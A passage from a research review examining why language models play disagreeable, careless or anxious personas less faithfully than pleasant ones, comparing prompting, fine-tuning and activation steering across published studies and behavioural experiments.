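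π_trained(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_base(*y* | *x*) · exp(β*r*(*x*, *y*))

Here π is the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x*, *r* is the reward for that answer, and β is the strength of the training. If the reward is Δ higher for pleasant answers than for unpleasant ones, training multiplies the odds of a pleasant answer by exp(βΔ).

Suppose βΔ is 2, which multiplies the odds of a pleasant answer by about 7.4. A model that chose pleasant answers half the time by default now chooses them 88% of the time. A cruel persona that stayed in character on 98% of questions now does so on 87%, while a kind persona improves from 98% to 99.7%. The log-odds change by the same amount for both personas, but the cruel one ends up further from always staying in character. This happens only if training rewards pleasantness even when the prompt asks for a cruel character. Training that rewards staying in character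 would have the opposite effect.

Dierking and colleagues also tested whether the models lacked the ability to take the other side or had it and didn't use it. They showed a model the same dilemma and asked which answer expressed a given view. On most questions where steering failed, the model failed this recognition task too. They then trained Llama 3.1 on recognition questions alone. Its success at both recognition and steering rose from near zero to over 90%, while its default stayed mostly the same. A model can therefore have a strongly one-sided default and still steer well, so evidence that alignment training produces such a default isn't evidence that the default makes steering harder.

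In the personality tests, chat models may be avoiding unpleasant answers rather than failing to identify them. In Okada and colleagues' study, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of adjectives almost exactly as people do, which suggests that chat models can identify unpleasant statements. A model might therefore identify "Insult people" as describing a disagreeable person but still not agree with it when playing one. Researchers could check this in Gemma 2 by asking which answer a disagreeable person would give.

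The training was also far more one-sided than a developer's would be, and Dierking and colleagues say it isn't meant to represent deployed models. All the models were easy to steer towards either side at the start, including GPT-4.1 mini, which had already been through OpenAI's alignment training. The experiment shows that training can cause this kind of resistance, but the fact that GPT-4.1 mini was easy to steer beforehand suggests that ordinary training doesn't always do so.

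*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models were usually worse than their base versions at tasks that require adapting to examples in the prompt, such as predicting one person's preferences. This is only indirect evidence about the asymmetry, because learning from examples differs from following a persona instruction and the result doesn't separate pleasant targets from unpleasant ones.

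### Rival explanations

At least six explanations could account for some of the asymmetry, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Pull of the default | Prompts cover equal shares of the distance in both directions |
| Avoidance of hostile statements | A few items cause most of the shortfall, and anxious personas succeed |
| Reluctance to appear incompetent | Models reject statements about poor ability, whatever the trait |
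| Mild reading of "low" | Adding "extremely" removes the asymmetry |
| Acquiescence | The direction depends on how many items are reverse-keyed |
| Limited ability | Small models fall short at both ends, and larger ones improve at both |

Alignment training could produce the first three explanations, but so could other things. For example, a pleasant default may come partly from pretraining, and a model's high rating of its own vocabulary may be accurate. Evidence for one of these explanations is therefore not necessarily evidence that alignment training is the cause.

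The idea that models are pulled back towards their default fits GPT-4o and Grok-3 in Samadi and Nixon's experiment, where prompts covered about 71% of the distance in each direction. It doesn't fit Gemma 2 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in Kao and Volkova's experiment, because both fully reached high agreeableness and conscientiousness but stopped short of the low ends. It also doesn't fit Llama 3 8B, which started near the middle but played calm people much better than anxious ones. In Blandfort and colleagues' study of moral choices, models with a clear preference were generally easier to push further towards it, even on a log-odds scale, but some models with very strong preferences were easier to move away from them.

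TRAIT provides another way to test whether trained defaults resist personas. If they do, prompts should work worst on the traits that training changed most. The table compares how instruction tuning changed each trait in Tulu 2 with how often the four prompted models chose an answer that fitted a persona in the opposite direction.

| Persona | Size of the opposing change from tuning | Answers that fitted the persona |
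|---|---|---|
| High psychopathy | 49.8 | 79.8% |
| High narcissism | 37.7 | 85.4% |
| High Machiavellianism | 35.4 | 87.3% |
| Low agreeableness | 22.9 | 86.6% |
| High neuroticism | 16.5 | 72.3% |
| Low conscientiousness | 10.4 | 70.5% |

The two personas that were hardest to elicit are the opposites of the two traits that alignment training changed least. The explanation predicts the reverse, but the comparison covers only six traits, and Tulu 2 wasn't among the prompted models. Lee and colleagues suspect that alignment tuning makes high psychopathy hard to elicit, but they prompted only aligned models, so they couldn't compare them with base models.

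Gemma 2 is the best example of a model avoiding hostile statements, since "Insult people" caused most of its shortfall on low agreeableness. But GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.00 on agreeableness with adjective prompts, so they gave the least agreeable answer to practically every item. TRAIT's psychopathy questions also include openly hostile options. *Alignment Pretraining* reproduces a question about a business dispute, where the psychopathic answers are to hack the rival's systems and to spread rumours. Models told to be psychopathic chose such answers about 80% of the time.

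*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) claims more broadly that safety training suppresses convincing portrayals of villains, which would affect whole characters instead of single statements. In Kao and Volkova's experiment, only Claude 3 Haiku showed that pattern for agreeableness, but it also fell well short on openness, where the low end is not villainous.

**Reluctance to appear incompetent** could explain why models playing people with low openness still claimed a rich vocabulary, and why Claude 3 Haiku still claimed to pay attention to details when told to be careless. But GPT-4o mini's low-openness score fell almost to the minimum with adjectives that included "unintelligent", so any reluctance was weak enough for a more explicit prompt to overcome. Researchers could separate self-flattery from accurate self-description by adding statements to the questionnaire about skills that a chat model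 lacks, such as being good at sports. A model trying to appear competent would claim those skills, while one that had dropped the persona and was describing itself would not.

Models may interpret "low" as mildly low rather than extremely low. Grok-3's constant scores of about 2 fit this explanation, and so does the small average asymmetry in experiments that used "extremely". But Mixtral and Llama 3 8B had clear asymmetries even with "extremely" in every adjective phrase.

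Acquiescence is the weakest candidate for a general cause, because it predicts the wrong order of traits in Kao and Volkova's data and the wrong kind of error on "Insult people". Meyer and colleagues argue that a common effect of alignment training is unlikely to cause response bias, since the bias runs in opposite directions in different models. Acquiescence could still help explain why anxious personas look easier on some questionnaires than on others.

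Larger models usually come closer to both ends of the trait range, and in some families the asymmetry shrinks too. But limited ability alone compresses scores without favouring either end, so it produces an asymmetry only when combined with something that leans one way, such as a pleasant default. For example, five of the 56 models in Meyer and colleagues' study, including Llama 3.2 1B, gave the same number for every item. On a balanced scale, such a model scores 3 under any persona and has no asymmetry.

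### The case of Llama 2-Chat

With the adjective prompts, the asymmetry was negative at all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat and positive at all three standard sizes of Flan-PaLM. Meta trained Llama 2-Chat for safety as well as helpfulness, whereas Google tuned Flan-PaLM mainly to follow instructions. This is evidence against alignment training being enough to cause the asymmetry, because the model with more safety training should then have shown it more clearly.

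This counts against a simple training explanation. On TRAIT, however, Llama 2-Chat 7B had the largest asymmetry of the four models that Lee and colleagues prompted, equivalent to about 1.0 point on a scale from 1 to 5. Models with the same training thus gave opposite results under different prompts and tests. Training may still contribute, but its effect has to depend on how researchers describe the persona and what they ask it.

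### The experiment that would decide it

The best test would be to give the same high and low personas to successive checkpoints of one model, from the base model through each stage of alignment training. Researchers would need each checkpoint's default score as well as its two prompted scores, because three effects could change the asymmetry.

| Effect of training | Default profile | Share covered towards desirable ends | Share covered towards undesirable ends |
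|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only the default | More desirable | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Creates resistance to unpleasant personas | May or may not change | Unchanged or higher | Lower |
| Improves role-playing in general | May or may not change | Higher | Higher |

No published study appears to have tested the same Big Five persona prompts on one model at successive stages of training. Lee and colleagues had a scenario test, persona prompts and three stages of one model, but they used the prompts on other models. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) used this design to study emotions. It gave identical prompts about emotions to six checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers release the versions from each training stage.

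*AntiPaSTO* (2026) also compared training stages of Olmo 3, but steered the model by changing its internal activity instead of its prompt. In the ordinary chat version, the effect on honesty fell over the stages from 1.8 to 0.3 on the paper's scale. In the version trained to reason step by step, it fell from 4.2 to 1.2 and then rose to 6.4. All the effects were small, but they suggest that different kinds of later training can make a model easier or harder to steer, so the persona experiment should include both versions.

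The base model would be the hardest to test, because its answers may be too inconsistent to measure. TRAIT is a better choice than a self-description questionnaire, since it needs only the probabilities of four answer letters, which a base model can supply by continuing the prompt. Researchers would also have to report reliability at each checkpoint. Otherwise, a base model that answered at random under both personas would appear to have no asymmetry, and researchers would wrongly attribute to training a preference that was already there but hidden by noise.

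## Can training or activation steering reach the levels that prompts miss?

Training or activation steering can reach these levels in most cases researchers have tested, although a better prompt often reaches them too. A model might miss a trait level because it can't express the trait that way, or because the prompt doesn't bring it out. If the same model reaches the level when researchers set the trait in another way, it has the ability, and the shortfall must have another cause, such as a tendency to stay near its default personality or to interpret "low" as only mildly low.

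Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. To make a model disagreeable, supervised fine-tuning would train it on a disagreeable speaker's replies, and preference tuning would mark the rude reply in each pair as the better one. Both methods change the model's parameters, so if either succeeds, the model may have had the ability already or may have learned it from the new training.

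Activation steering leaves the parameters alone. As a model processes text, it holds a long list of numbers that represents what it has read so far. Researchers record these numbers while the model expresses a trait and again while it doesn't, and take the difference between the two averages as the trait's direction. They then add a multiple of that direction to the model's internal state as it writes:

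*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the internal state, *v* is the direction and α is the strength, which can be negative to push the other way. Steering doesn't train the model, so if it works, that is better evidence that the model already had the ability. But researchers usually collect the recordings by prompting the same model to show the trait, so prompts must already be able to elicit the trait to some extent.

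### Training on example dialogues

In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on 100,000 short dialogues. To create the dialogues, they first trained one helper model per trait on about 846,000 Facebook posts labelled with their writers' Big Five scores. Another model then wrote ten replies to each of 10,000 invented social situations, one for the high and one for the low level of each trait, with the helpers influencing its choice of words. In a check on generated posts, a classifier recognised the intended level 80% of the time, so some dialogues probably show their trait only weakly.

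The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3 Instruct on these dialogues. For preference tuning, they used the reply written for the opposite level as the rejected reply. Each model then took the BFI and a 120-item version of the IPIP-NEO five times. The trained models still received an instruction naming the trait and level, so the experiment compares prompting alone with prompting plus training.

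The table gives the score for the low level, then for the high level. We calculated the last three columns, which could be off by up to 0.1 because the published scores have one decimal place.

| Model and test | Method | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Shortfall, undesirable ends | Shortfall, desirable ends | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, BFI | Prompt | 2.4 / 4.9 | 1.9 / 4.9 | 1.6 / 4.1 | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
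| 8B, BFI | Supervised | 1.2 / 5.0 | 1.6 / 5.0 | 2.5 / 4.1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 8B, BFI | Preference | 1.0 / 4.8 | 1.6 / 5.0 | 1.1 / 3.5 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 8B, IPIP-NEO | Prompt | 2.3 / 4.6 | 2.3 / 4.5 | 2.6 / 4.2 | 1.13 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 8B, IPIP-NEO | Supervised | 1.8 / 4.0 | 2.7 / 4.5 | 2.0 / 4.3 | 1.07 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| 8B, IPIP-NEO | Preference | 1.2 / 4.5 | 2.9 / 5.0 | 3.7 / 3.8 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 0.03 |
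| 70B, BFI | Prompt | 1.5 / 4.9 | 1.6 / 5.0 | 1.6 / 5.0 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 70B, BFI | Supervised | 1.6 / 5.0 | 1.4 / 5.0 | 1.1 / 5.0 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 70B, BFI | Preference | 1.8 / 5.0 | 1.5 / 5.0 | 1.1 / 5.0 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 70B, IPIP-NEO | Prompt | 1.1 / 4.8 | 1.4 / 5.0 | 1.7 / 4.9 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 70B, IPIP-NEO | Supervised | 1.0 / 4.9 | 1.3 / 5.0 | 1.2 / 4.9 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
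| 70B, IPIP-NEO | Preference | 1.0 / 4.9 | 1.6 / 5.0 | 1.1 / 5.0 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Training helped the 8B model play a disagreeable person. Its agreeableness score on the BFI fell from 2.4 with a prompt to 1.2 after supervised tuning and 1.0 after preference tuning. Its score on the IPIP-NEO also fell.

The other two undesirable ends show no such gain in the 8B model. On the IPIP-NEO, the score for low conscientiousness rose from 2.3 to 2.7 and 2.9, when it should have fallen. The score for high neuroticism never exceeded 4.3, and preference tuning lowered it on both tests. After preference tuning, the 8B model scored 3.8 on the IPIP-NEO when told to be anxious and 3.7 when told to be calm, so it had almost stopped responding to the instruction.

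The 70B model had little left to gain at the undesirable ends, since a plain instruction already took it to 5.0 on high neuroticism in the BFI. Li and colleagues report that training was especially good at producing low scores, which is mostly true of their averages over five traits. But much of the 70B model's improvement came from low neuroticism, a desirable end. After training, its asymmetry on the BFI grew because it reached the desirable ends almost exactly but still did not reach the lowest scores on agreeableness and conscientiousness.

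Putting ten of the dialogues in the 70B model's prompt, without training it on them, worked worse than the plain instruction. The model scored 2.0 on BFI agreeableness when the target was low, and only 3.6 on neuroticism when the target was high.

### Steering compared with prompting

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, steering and both kinds of fine-tuning on four open models. Prompting was the most effective method overall. For extraversion, the main personality example, prompts that included examples produced the widest gap between introverts and extraverts. Steering matched or beat the best prompt on scenario answers and writing style, but only when the researchers confined it to a small part of the model. The fine-tuned models did well on a questionnaire but poorly on the scenario and writing-style tests, which is a reason for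 caution about the questionnaire gains in *BIG5-CHAT*.

They also found that models are already highly agreeable by default, which limits how far any method can raise that trait. This headroom problem applies at the desirable end of the trait, so it can't explain why low agreeableness is sometimes hard to reach.

*PERSONA* (2026) reports separate scores for each end of a trait. Feng, Zhao and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B Instruct and had it answer about 90 situational questions per trait. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how strongly it showed the requested end, so the target is always 5. The last three columns show the sum of the scores for the two ends, so their maximum is 10.

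| Trait | Undesirable end, steered | Desirable end, steered | Sum, steered | Sum, prompted with a description | Sum, prompted with one adjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 4.75 (antagonistic) | 4.94 (compassionate) | 9.69 | 9.68 | 9.72 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.80 (careless) | 4.46 (dependable) | 9.26 | 9.24 | 9.24 |
| Neuroticism | 4.90 (nervous) | 4.89 (calm) | 9.79 | 9.54 | 7.18 |

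The steered model fell short by an average of 0.18 at the undesirable ends and 0.24 at the desirable ones, so its asymmetry was about −0.05. Feng and colleagues interpret the high scores for careless and antagonistic as a sign that steering overcomes limits that prompts cannot. Their results don't support this for agreeableness, because a prompt also scored 4.75 for antagonistic. The appendix lists that score under the one-adjective prompt, although the variances in the same row match the description prompt. Either way, the one-adjective prompt must have scored at least 4.72, because its two scores add up to 9.72 and neither can exceed 5. Steering had a large advantage only on neuroticism, and only over the one-adjective prompt.

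"Dependable" has the lowest steered score of all ten trait ends. The researchers attribute this to a ceiling effect, in which the model is already so reliable that steering can't add much. They base this on another model, Qwen2.5 7B, which scored 93.5 out of 100 for dependability without steering and 93.7 with it. But a ceiling effect would only explain a small increase, and the puzzle here is a low final score. Calmness started even higher in Qwen2.5, at 96.1, yet the steered Llama model scored 4.89 for it.

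The questions or the rater may be limiting the scores. Steering, both kinds of prompt and supervised fine-tuning all had total scores between 9.23 and 9.26 on conscientiousness. Such different methods would probably not agree so closely unless the test itself made higher scores hard to get, perhaps because few of the questions leave much room to show dependability in a reply.

Qwen2.5 was harder to steer on some traits. At the highest strength, carelessness rose from 2.8 to 96.2 and nervousness from 13.0 to 96.8, but self-interest rose only from 7.7 to 20.8. The researchers attribute this small rise to safety training. That is possible, but they define self-interest mildly (competitive, sceptical and direct), and "solitary" also reached only 62.4, although solitude doesn't conflict with safety. The results also depend on the questions. In a separate check with scenarios adapted from the BFI,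 three human experts rated 20 replies per trait across all the steering strengths. Self-interest averaged 2.38 out of 5 and carelessness 2.22, so the large gap between them disappeared.

### One model under five methods

Fitz and colleagues' adjective experiment also included Llama 3 8B, so we can compare how far short of the same three undesirable trait extremes each method left it. All the shortfalls are on a 1 to 5 scale, but the steering scores come from ratings of the model's replies, while the others come from versions of the IPIP-NEO.

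| Method | Low agreeableness | Low conscientiousness | High neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Adjectives with "extremely" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Preference tuning | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Steering | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

At least one method came within about 0.3 points of each end, so this model seems able to express all of these levels. For carelessness, strongly worded adjectives were enough and worked far better than either kind of training. Much of the shortfall under a plain instruction therefore comes from the instruction.

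For high neuroticism, however, every prompt and training method missed the target by at least 0.7 points on the questionnaire, while steering almost reached it on rated replies. The description prompt also did well on those replies, scoring 4.77 for nervous in the same appendix row. (That row gives the same score for calm, so the researchers may have halved a total instead of scoring nervous and calm separately.) The model may be able to write like an anxious person but still give less extreme ratings to statements about anxiety.

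### Defaults that match professional norms

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits in two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, using steering to map which ones the models show without any persona. They used gpt-oss-20b to rate both models' replies from 0 to 100. They called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 by default and steering added no more than 10 points, "steerable" if it started below 70 and steering added at least 10, and "intractable" otherwise.

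Seventeen of the traits describe how a therapist might behave. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged seven of them desirable and ten undesirable. Both models showed the same six traits by default, including empathy and trustworthiness, and all six were judged desirable. The seventh desirable trait was an exploratory style of questioning, which the psychologist favored only in moderation.

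None of the ten undesirable traits was a default in either model. The paper describes all ten as steerable, but its totals list only ten steerable traits per model, including the exploratory style, so the correct figure is probably nine out of ten. Steerable traits scored below 70 at first, but they weren't necessarily absent.

The undesirable traits include excessive validation and premature reassurance, which are closer to too much kindness than too little. The models' defaults thus match what a professional would consider good practice, which is more specific than being pleasant. Rudeness, the listed trait most like low agreeableness, was steerable in both models. In Qwen3-8B, steering raised it by 41 points on average, the second-largest gain of the 53 traits.

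The two models differed most on 19 general traits, which include the Big Five. In Qwen3-8B, 16 were steerable and none was intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, only seven were steerable and four were intractable, and the model refused to write the examples needed to test another. Some personality directions that easily moved Qwen3-8B had little effect on gpt-oss-20b. The models differ in developer, size and training, so the cause is unclear. There is also some doubt about the ratings, because gpt-oss-20b rated both models' replies and may have rated its own differently. The labels are rough too, since changing the 10-point cutoff to 5 or 15 reclassified up to ten traits per model.

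### Is the result a caricature, or incoherent?

A steered model could get a high trait score by exaggerating wildly or by producing damaged text that a rater mistakes for the trait. The best evidence for this objection comes from Banayeeanzade and colleagues' emotion experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Coherence is scored from 1 to 5.

| Method | Replies showing the intended emotion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
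| No steering | Not applicable | 4.7 |
| Strongly worded prompt with examples | 87.3% | 4.3 |
| Moderate steering | 72.7% | 4.0 |
| Strong steering | 92.4% | 1.7 |

Steering outperformed the prompt only when it was strong enough to make the text nearly incoherent. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* found a similar limit in Llama 3.3 70B, where strong steering produced gibberish. Weaker steering changed which statements about extraversion the model chose but hardly changed its free text. When the prompt described a character, steering had no visible effect even on which statements the model chose.

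How much steering damages a model's output depends on how researchers find the steering direction. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, compared two ways of steering an 8B model on TRAIT. With an older method, which uses the difference between two averages, the model couldn't answer about 20% of the questions for conscientiousness and extraversion and produced almost no meaningful output for neuroticism. Their own method separates the internal state into many narrow features and steers with one of them. It moved most traits in both directions with almost no loss of valid answers. However, valid answers to multiple-choice questions don't show that longer text would stay coherent.

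Steering may also have inflated some of the audit's gains by damaging the text. Exaggeration and hallucination were among the most steerable traits in Qwen3-8B, and a model pushed hard in any direction might start to exaggerate or make things up. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test random directions of the same size, which would have shown how much of the effect was specific to each trait. When they steered towards two steerable traits at once, both traits fell by more than 20 points in 40 of 120 pairs, including anger with evil. Prompts may work better for a character with several unpleasant traits, since Llama 4 Maverick came close to all three undesirable ends when Fitz and colleagues asked for them together.

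Prompting can exaggerate traits too. In the extraversion experiment, prompts with examples made nearly every scenario answer score 5 out of 5, which is more extreme than any real extravert would be. The tests also reward exaggeration, because a rater who scores only how strongly a reply shows carelessness will give top marks to an unrealistically careless one. Supervised fine-tuning was more realistic, in that it reproduced the correlations between people's traits more closely than prompting did.

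Supervised tuning also did the least damage to other abilities. The default Llama 3 70B model averaged 59.8% on two mathematics tests. When made careless, it averaged 32.1% with prompting, 54.4% with preference tuning and 62.5% with supervised tuning. For high neuroticism, the figures were 29.1%, 22.1% and 59.4%, in the same order. After supervised tuning, the model gave questionnaire answers typical of a very careless person but was no worse at mathematics, which rules out general damage as the cause. But a person that careless would probably make more mistakes, so the trait may not have affected much beyond the questionnaire.

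## Do disagreeable, careless and neurotic personas hold up in behaviour and over long conversations?

Disagreeable personas usually change what a model does, sometimes drastically. Careless personas have had little effect in most tasks researchers have tried, and neurotic personas often change behaviour in ways that don't match how neurotic people behave. Researchers know much less about how long these personas last, because no published study appears to have tracked both ends of a trait through a long conversation.

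We can judge a persona's behaviour by whether the model acts as the description says, or by whether it acts as real people with that trait do. Several of the experiments below use the second standard, which a model can fail even while playing its character very well.

### An agreeable persona that changed only the questionnaire

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues gave 12 tuned models an agreeable persona, then measured their BFI scores and their sycophancy, or tendency to adopt someone else's opinion. Each model answered a moral dilemma, then received it again with a user's opposing view, and they recorded whether it changed its answer. They paired a second, self-control persona with a gambling task in which the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over.

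The researchers then used logistic regression to predict from the results whether a model had been using a persona. An increase of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds of a persona by roughly 37 to 81, depending on how the prompt described the persona. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by only 0.95 to 1.38. Results on the gambling task didn't predict the self-control persona either.

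These odds measure how easily a persona can be detected, not how far it moved the model. An agreeable persona can raise the score only slightly, because the score starts near the top of the scale. If repeated answers vary little, a rise from 4.3 to 4.9 is easy to detect, but it may be too small to affect how often a model gives way in an argument. A disagreeable persona could have moved the score several times as far, but the experiment didn't include one. The experiment therefore shows that a questionnaire score can change without a matching change in behaviour, but not whether this happens more at the undesirable ends of the traits.

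### Cruel teachers

*Assessing Social Alignment* (Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues, 2024) used the nine-level adjective prompts to test both high and low trait levels. Every model's answers to the 300-item IPIP-NEO followed its persona. The researchers then put the models through two classic psychology experiments.

In the Milgram experiment, an experimenter orders a "teacher" to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after each wrong answer. At 315 volts the learner pounds on the wall and stops answering. The model continued the story as the teacher, and the researchers recorded the shock level at which the teacher quit. The table gives the average level over about 50 runs per persona. A higher level means the teacher gave more shocks.

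| Model | Least agreeable | No persona | Most agreeable | Least conscientious | Most conscientious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.9 | 29.4 | 5.5 | 28.5 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.4 | 33.4 | 24.7 | 33.3 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 15.4 | 19.1 | 25.3 |

Disagreeable teachers rarely quit, while GPT-4o's agreeable teachers all stopped before the learner showed serious distress. A human version of the experiment found the opposite. More agreeable people gave stronger shocks, perhaps because they found it harder to disobey the experimenter. The models seem to have treated agreeableness as kindness to the victim, and Zakazov and colleagues describe the trait as a proxy for how good or evil the teacher was. The personas therefore failed to predict human behaviour, but the disagreeable one did act as its adjectives ("unkind", "selfish") describe.

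The agreeable persona moved GPT-4o by 24 levels and the disagreeable one by only 4.5, because the default teacher was already close to the cruel end. On questionnaires, the agreeable persona has less room to move the model because the default is already close to the agreeable end. A model's default behaviour can therefore be far from its default questionnaire answers, and researchers have to measure both before comparing how far personas move it in each direction.

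GPT-4o refused on safety grounds nine times without a persona, five times as the least agreeable teacher and once as the most agreeable, so the unkind persona did not trigger more refusals than having no persona. But the researchers dropped Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it kept apologising that it couldn't pretend, so the results cover only models that would play the scene.

The other experiment was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the model accepts or rejects the split. More agreeable people and more open people both tend to accept more unfair offers. More agreeable models also accepted more, though only GPT-4's acceptance rose steadily across the nine levels of agreeableness. More open models accepted less. Across both experiments, models matched the human trend in one of four cases (agreeableness in the ultimatum game) and went against it in two (openness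 in the ultimatum game and agreeableness in the Milgram experiment). In the fourth, conscientiousness had no significant effect on the shocks.

### Hard bargainers

In simulated negotiations, a disagreeable persona affected a whole series of decisions. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, had a model with a persona play a buyer demanding a full refund from a seller with no persona. They measured concession as 100% minus the refund the buyer was still asking for. Agreeable buyers had conceded more than 40% by the final turns, while disagreeable buyers stayed below 10% for most of the dialogue. No disagreeable buyer reached an agreement, but 20% of agreeable buyers did. The agreement rates are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten dialogues per persona, so the concessions are better evidence than the agreements.

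Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, found a similar effect in newer models using more strongly worded prompts, which described disagreeable agents in terms such as "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish". When two such agents bargained over a product, GPT-4o's agreement rate fell from 37% to 1%, and the rates for DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 0%. With agreeable agents, GPT-4o's rate rose to 71%, DeepSeek's from 18% to 26%, and Claude's to 60%.

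A prompt that calls an agent "very uncooperative" comes close to an instruction to refuse every deal. To check for this, Keluskar and colleagues compared the disagreeable agents with agents told to keep making proposals but never accept one. Unlike these, the disagreeable agents moved away from their opening offers and made counteroffers at nearly the usual rate, though they rarely accepted. The researchers also tested more neutral wording and found that the negative adjectives had inflated the effect. The remaining effect varied from model to model.

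When the same personas worked together in teams, disagreements rose from almost none to about half of what the Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Grok-3 agents expressed to each other. This is some of the best evidence that a Claude 4 model will play a disagreeable character. The effect on the work depended on the task. When five agents developed research ideas, GPT-4o completed 3.5 milestones instead of 10.5, while Claude stayed near its usual level. When three agents wrote a computer game, only Grok-3's output fell significantly. Keluskar and colleagues suggest that code has to meet formal requirements even if the agents are rude to each other.

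The paper describes the disagreeable persona's effects as large and the agreeable persona's as close to zero. These effects are measured from a default that was already cooperative in the team tasks, so they don't show how close either persona came to its target. The description also doesn't fit the bargaining results well, because agreeable agents roughly doubled the agreement rate in two of the three models.

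*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets three points if both cooperate and one if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five and the other gets none. The models played ten-round games against five fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move. In the persona experiment, the prompt set one trait to 1 or 5 and kept the other four at the model's own BFI scores. Agreeableness had the largest effect on cooperation in all three models, and the other traits had limited effect.

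In an earlier stage of that experiment, the researchers told each model its own measured scores, including its high agreeableness, without changing any of them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o then cooperated more with opponents that always defected or played at random, and so lost points. If the models had already been acting on those scores, the reminder should have made no difference. This is further evidence that a model's default questionnaire profile doesn't match its default behaviour.

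### Careless and neurotic personas

Low conscientiousness has produced much weaker effects. It made no significant difference in the Milgram experiment, although Llama 3.3's careless teachers quit about five levels earlier than its default ones. In Keluskar and colleagues' coding task, neither high nor low conscientiousness significantly changed how many milestones a team completed. The prisoner's dilemma is a poor test of this trait, because carelessness isn't obviously related to cooperation and the prompt described low conscientiousness as being spontaneous and flexible.

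Llama 3 70B's mathematics scores dropped when Li and colleagues prompted it to be careless, which is the clearest counterexample. A coding team, by contrast, revises its work over several rounds, so a careless draft may be corrected along the way. The models also differ. A fairer test would give the same model a careless and a careful persona on a task where carelessness causes visible errors, such as proofreading a long document.

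Neurotic personas affect behaviour, but the effect depends on the situation. In Han, Kwon and Gratch's refund dispute, anxious buyers conceded as little as disagreeable ones. In a cooperative task, where two agents had to agree on which artworks to save from a fire, anxious agents reached agreement 90% of the time and calm ones 30%. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because an anxious person might well be stubborn with an opponent and give in to a teammate.

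Comparisons with people are less favourable. In a game where players moved around and chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours, neurotic people tended to switch strategies often. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) found that neurotic agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash instead moved away from the others and switched slightly less often than calm agents. In games between agents and human users, *Words or Deeds?* (2026) found that the neurotic agent cooperated less than agents with other personas, but still cooperated 67.5% of the time.

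### Do undesirable personas drift back faster?

There is some evidence of reversion, the drift back towards the default profile. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which persona effects often weakened over long interactions. Other instructions also lose their effect. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which many models followed a user's stated preferences less than 10% of the time after ten turns. Neither result compares desirable personas with undesirable ones.

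The refund dispute comes closest to a turn-by-turn comparison, and its disagreeable buyers showed little sign of softening. But the dialogues were short, and the buyers' earlier demands were visible to the model, so it may have held firm just to stay consistent with what it had already written. The agreeable buyers conceded more over time, but this doesn't show that their persona strengthened, since bargaining normally brings the two sides closer.

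In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues measured how much a persona's answers vary. They gave models the BFI and a questionnaire on dark traits, shuffling the questions 250 times. The personas included a teacher, a Buddhist monk, and two based on diagnostic criteria for antisocial personality disorder and schizophrenia. Both clinical personas scored lower on positive traits and higher on negative ones than the default assistant. The researchers conclude that personas meant to be misaligned are less consistent, but they report a significant increase in variability only for the schizophrenia persona. The monk's answers were more consistent than the assistant's.

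A cruel character's answers can fluctuate around its score without moving back towards the default, so variability doesn't necessarily mean reversion. Variability also depends on how extreme the scores are. A persona that answers 5 to every item about kindness can only vary downwards, while one that stops at 2 or 3 can vary in both directions. An undesirable persona that doesn't reach the end of the scale may therefore look unstable for that reason alone.

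Tosato and colleagues also tested models on questionnaires with and without the earlier questions and answers in the prompt. Including them made answers more variable in models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger ones. If the same applies to personas, small models would be the most likely to lose theirs. But the prompts included only earlier questionnaire items, which may affect a model differently from twenty turns of ordinary conversation.

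Even if both personas drift back towards the model's default at the same rate, the undesirable one will appear to drift further because it starts further away. In the earlier example, where the default agreeableness is 4.4, the disagreeable persona's score would change more than the agreeable one's if each went halfway back.

| | Kind persona | Cruel persona | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
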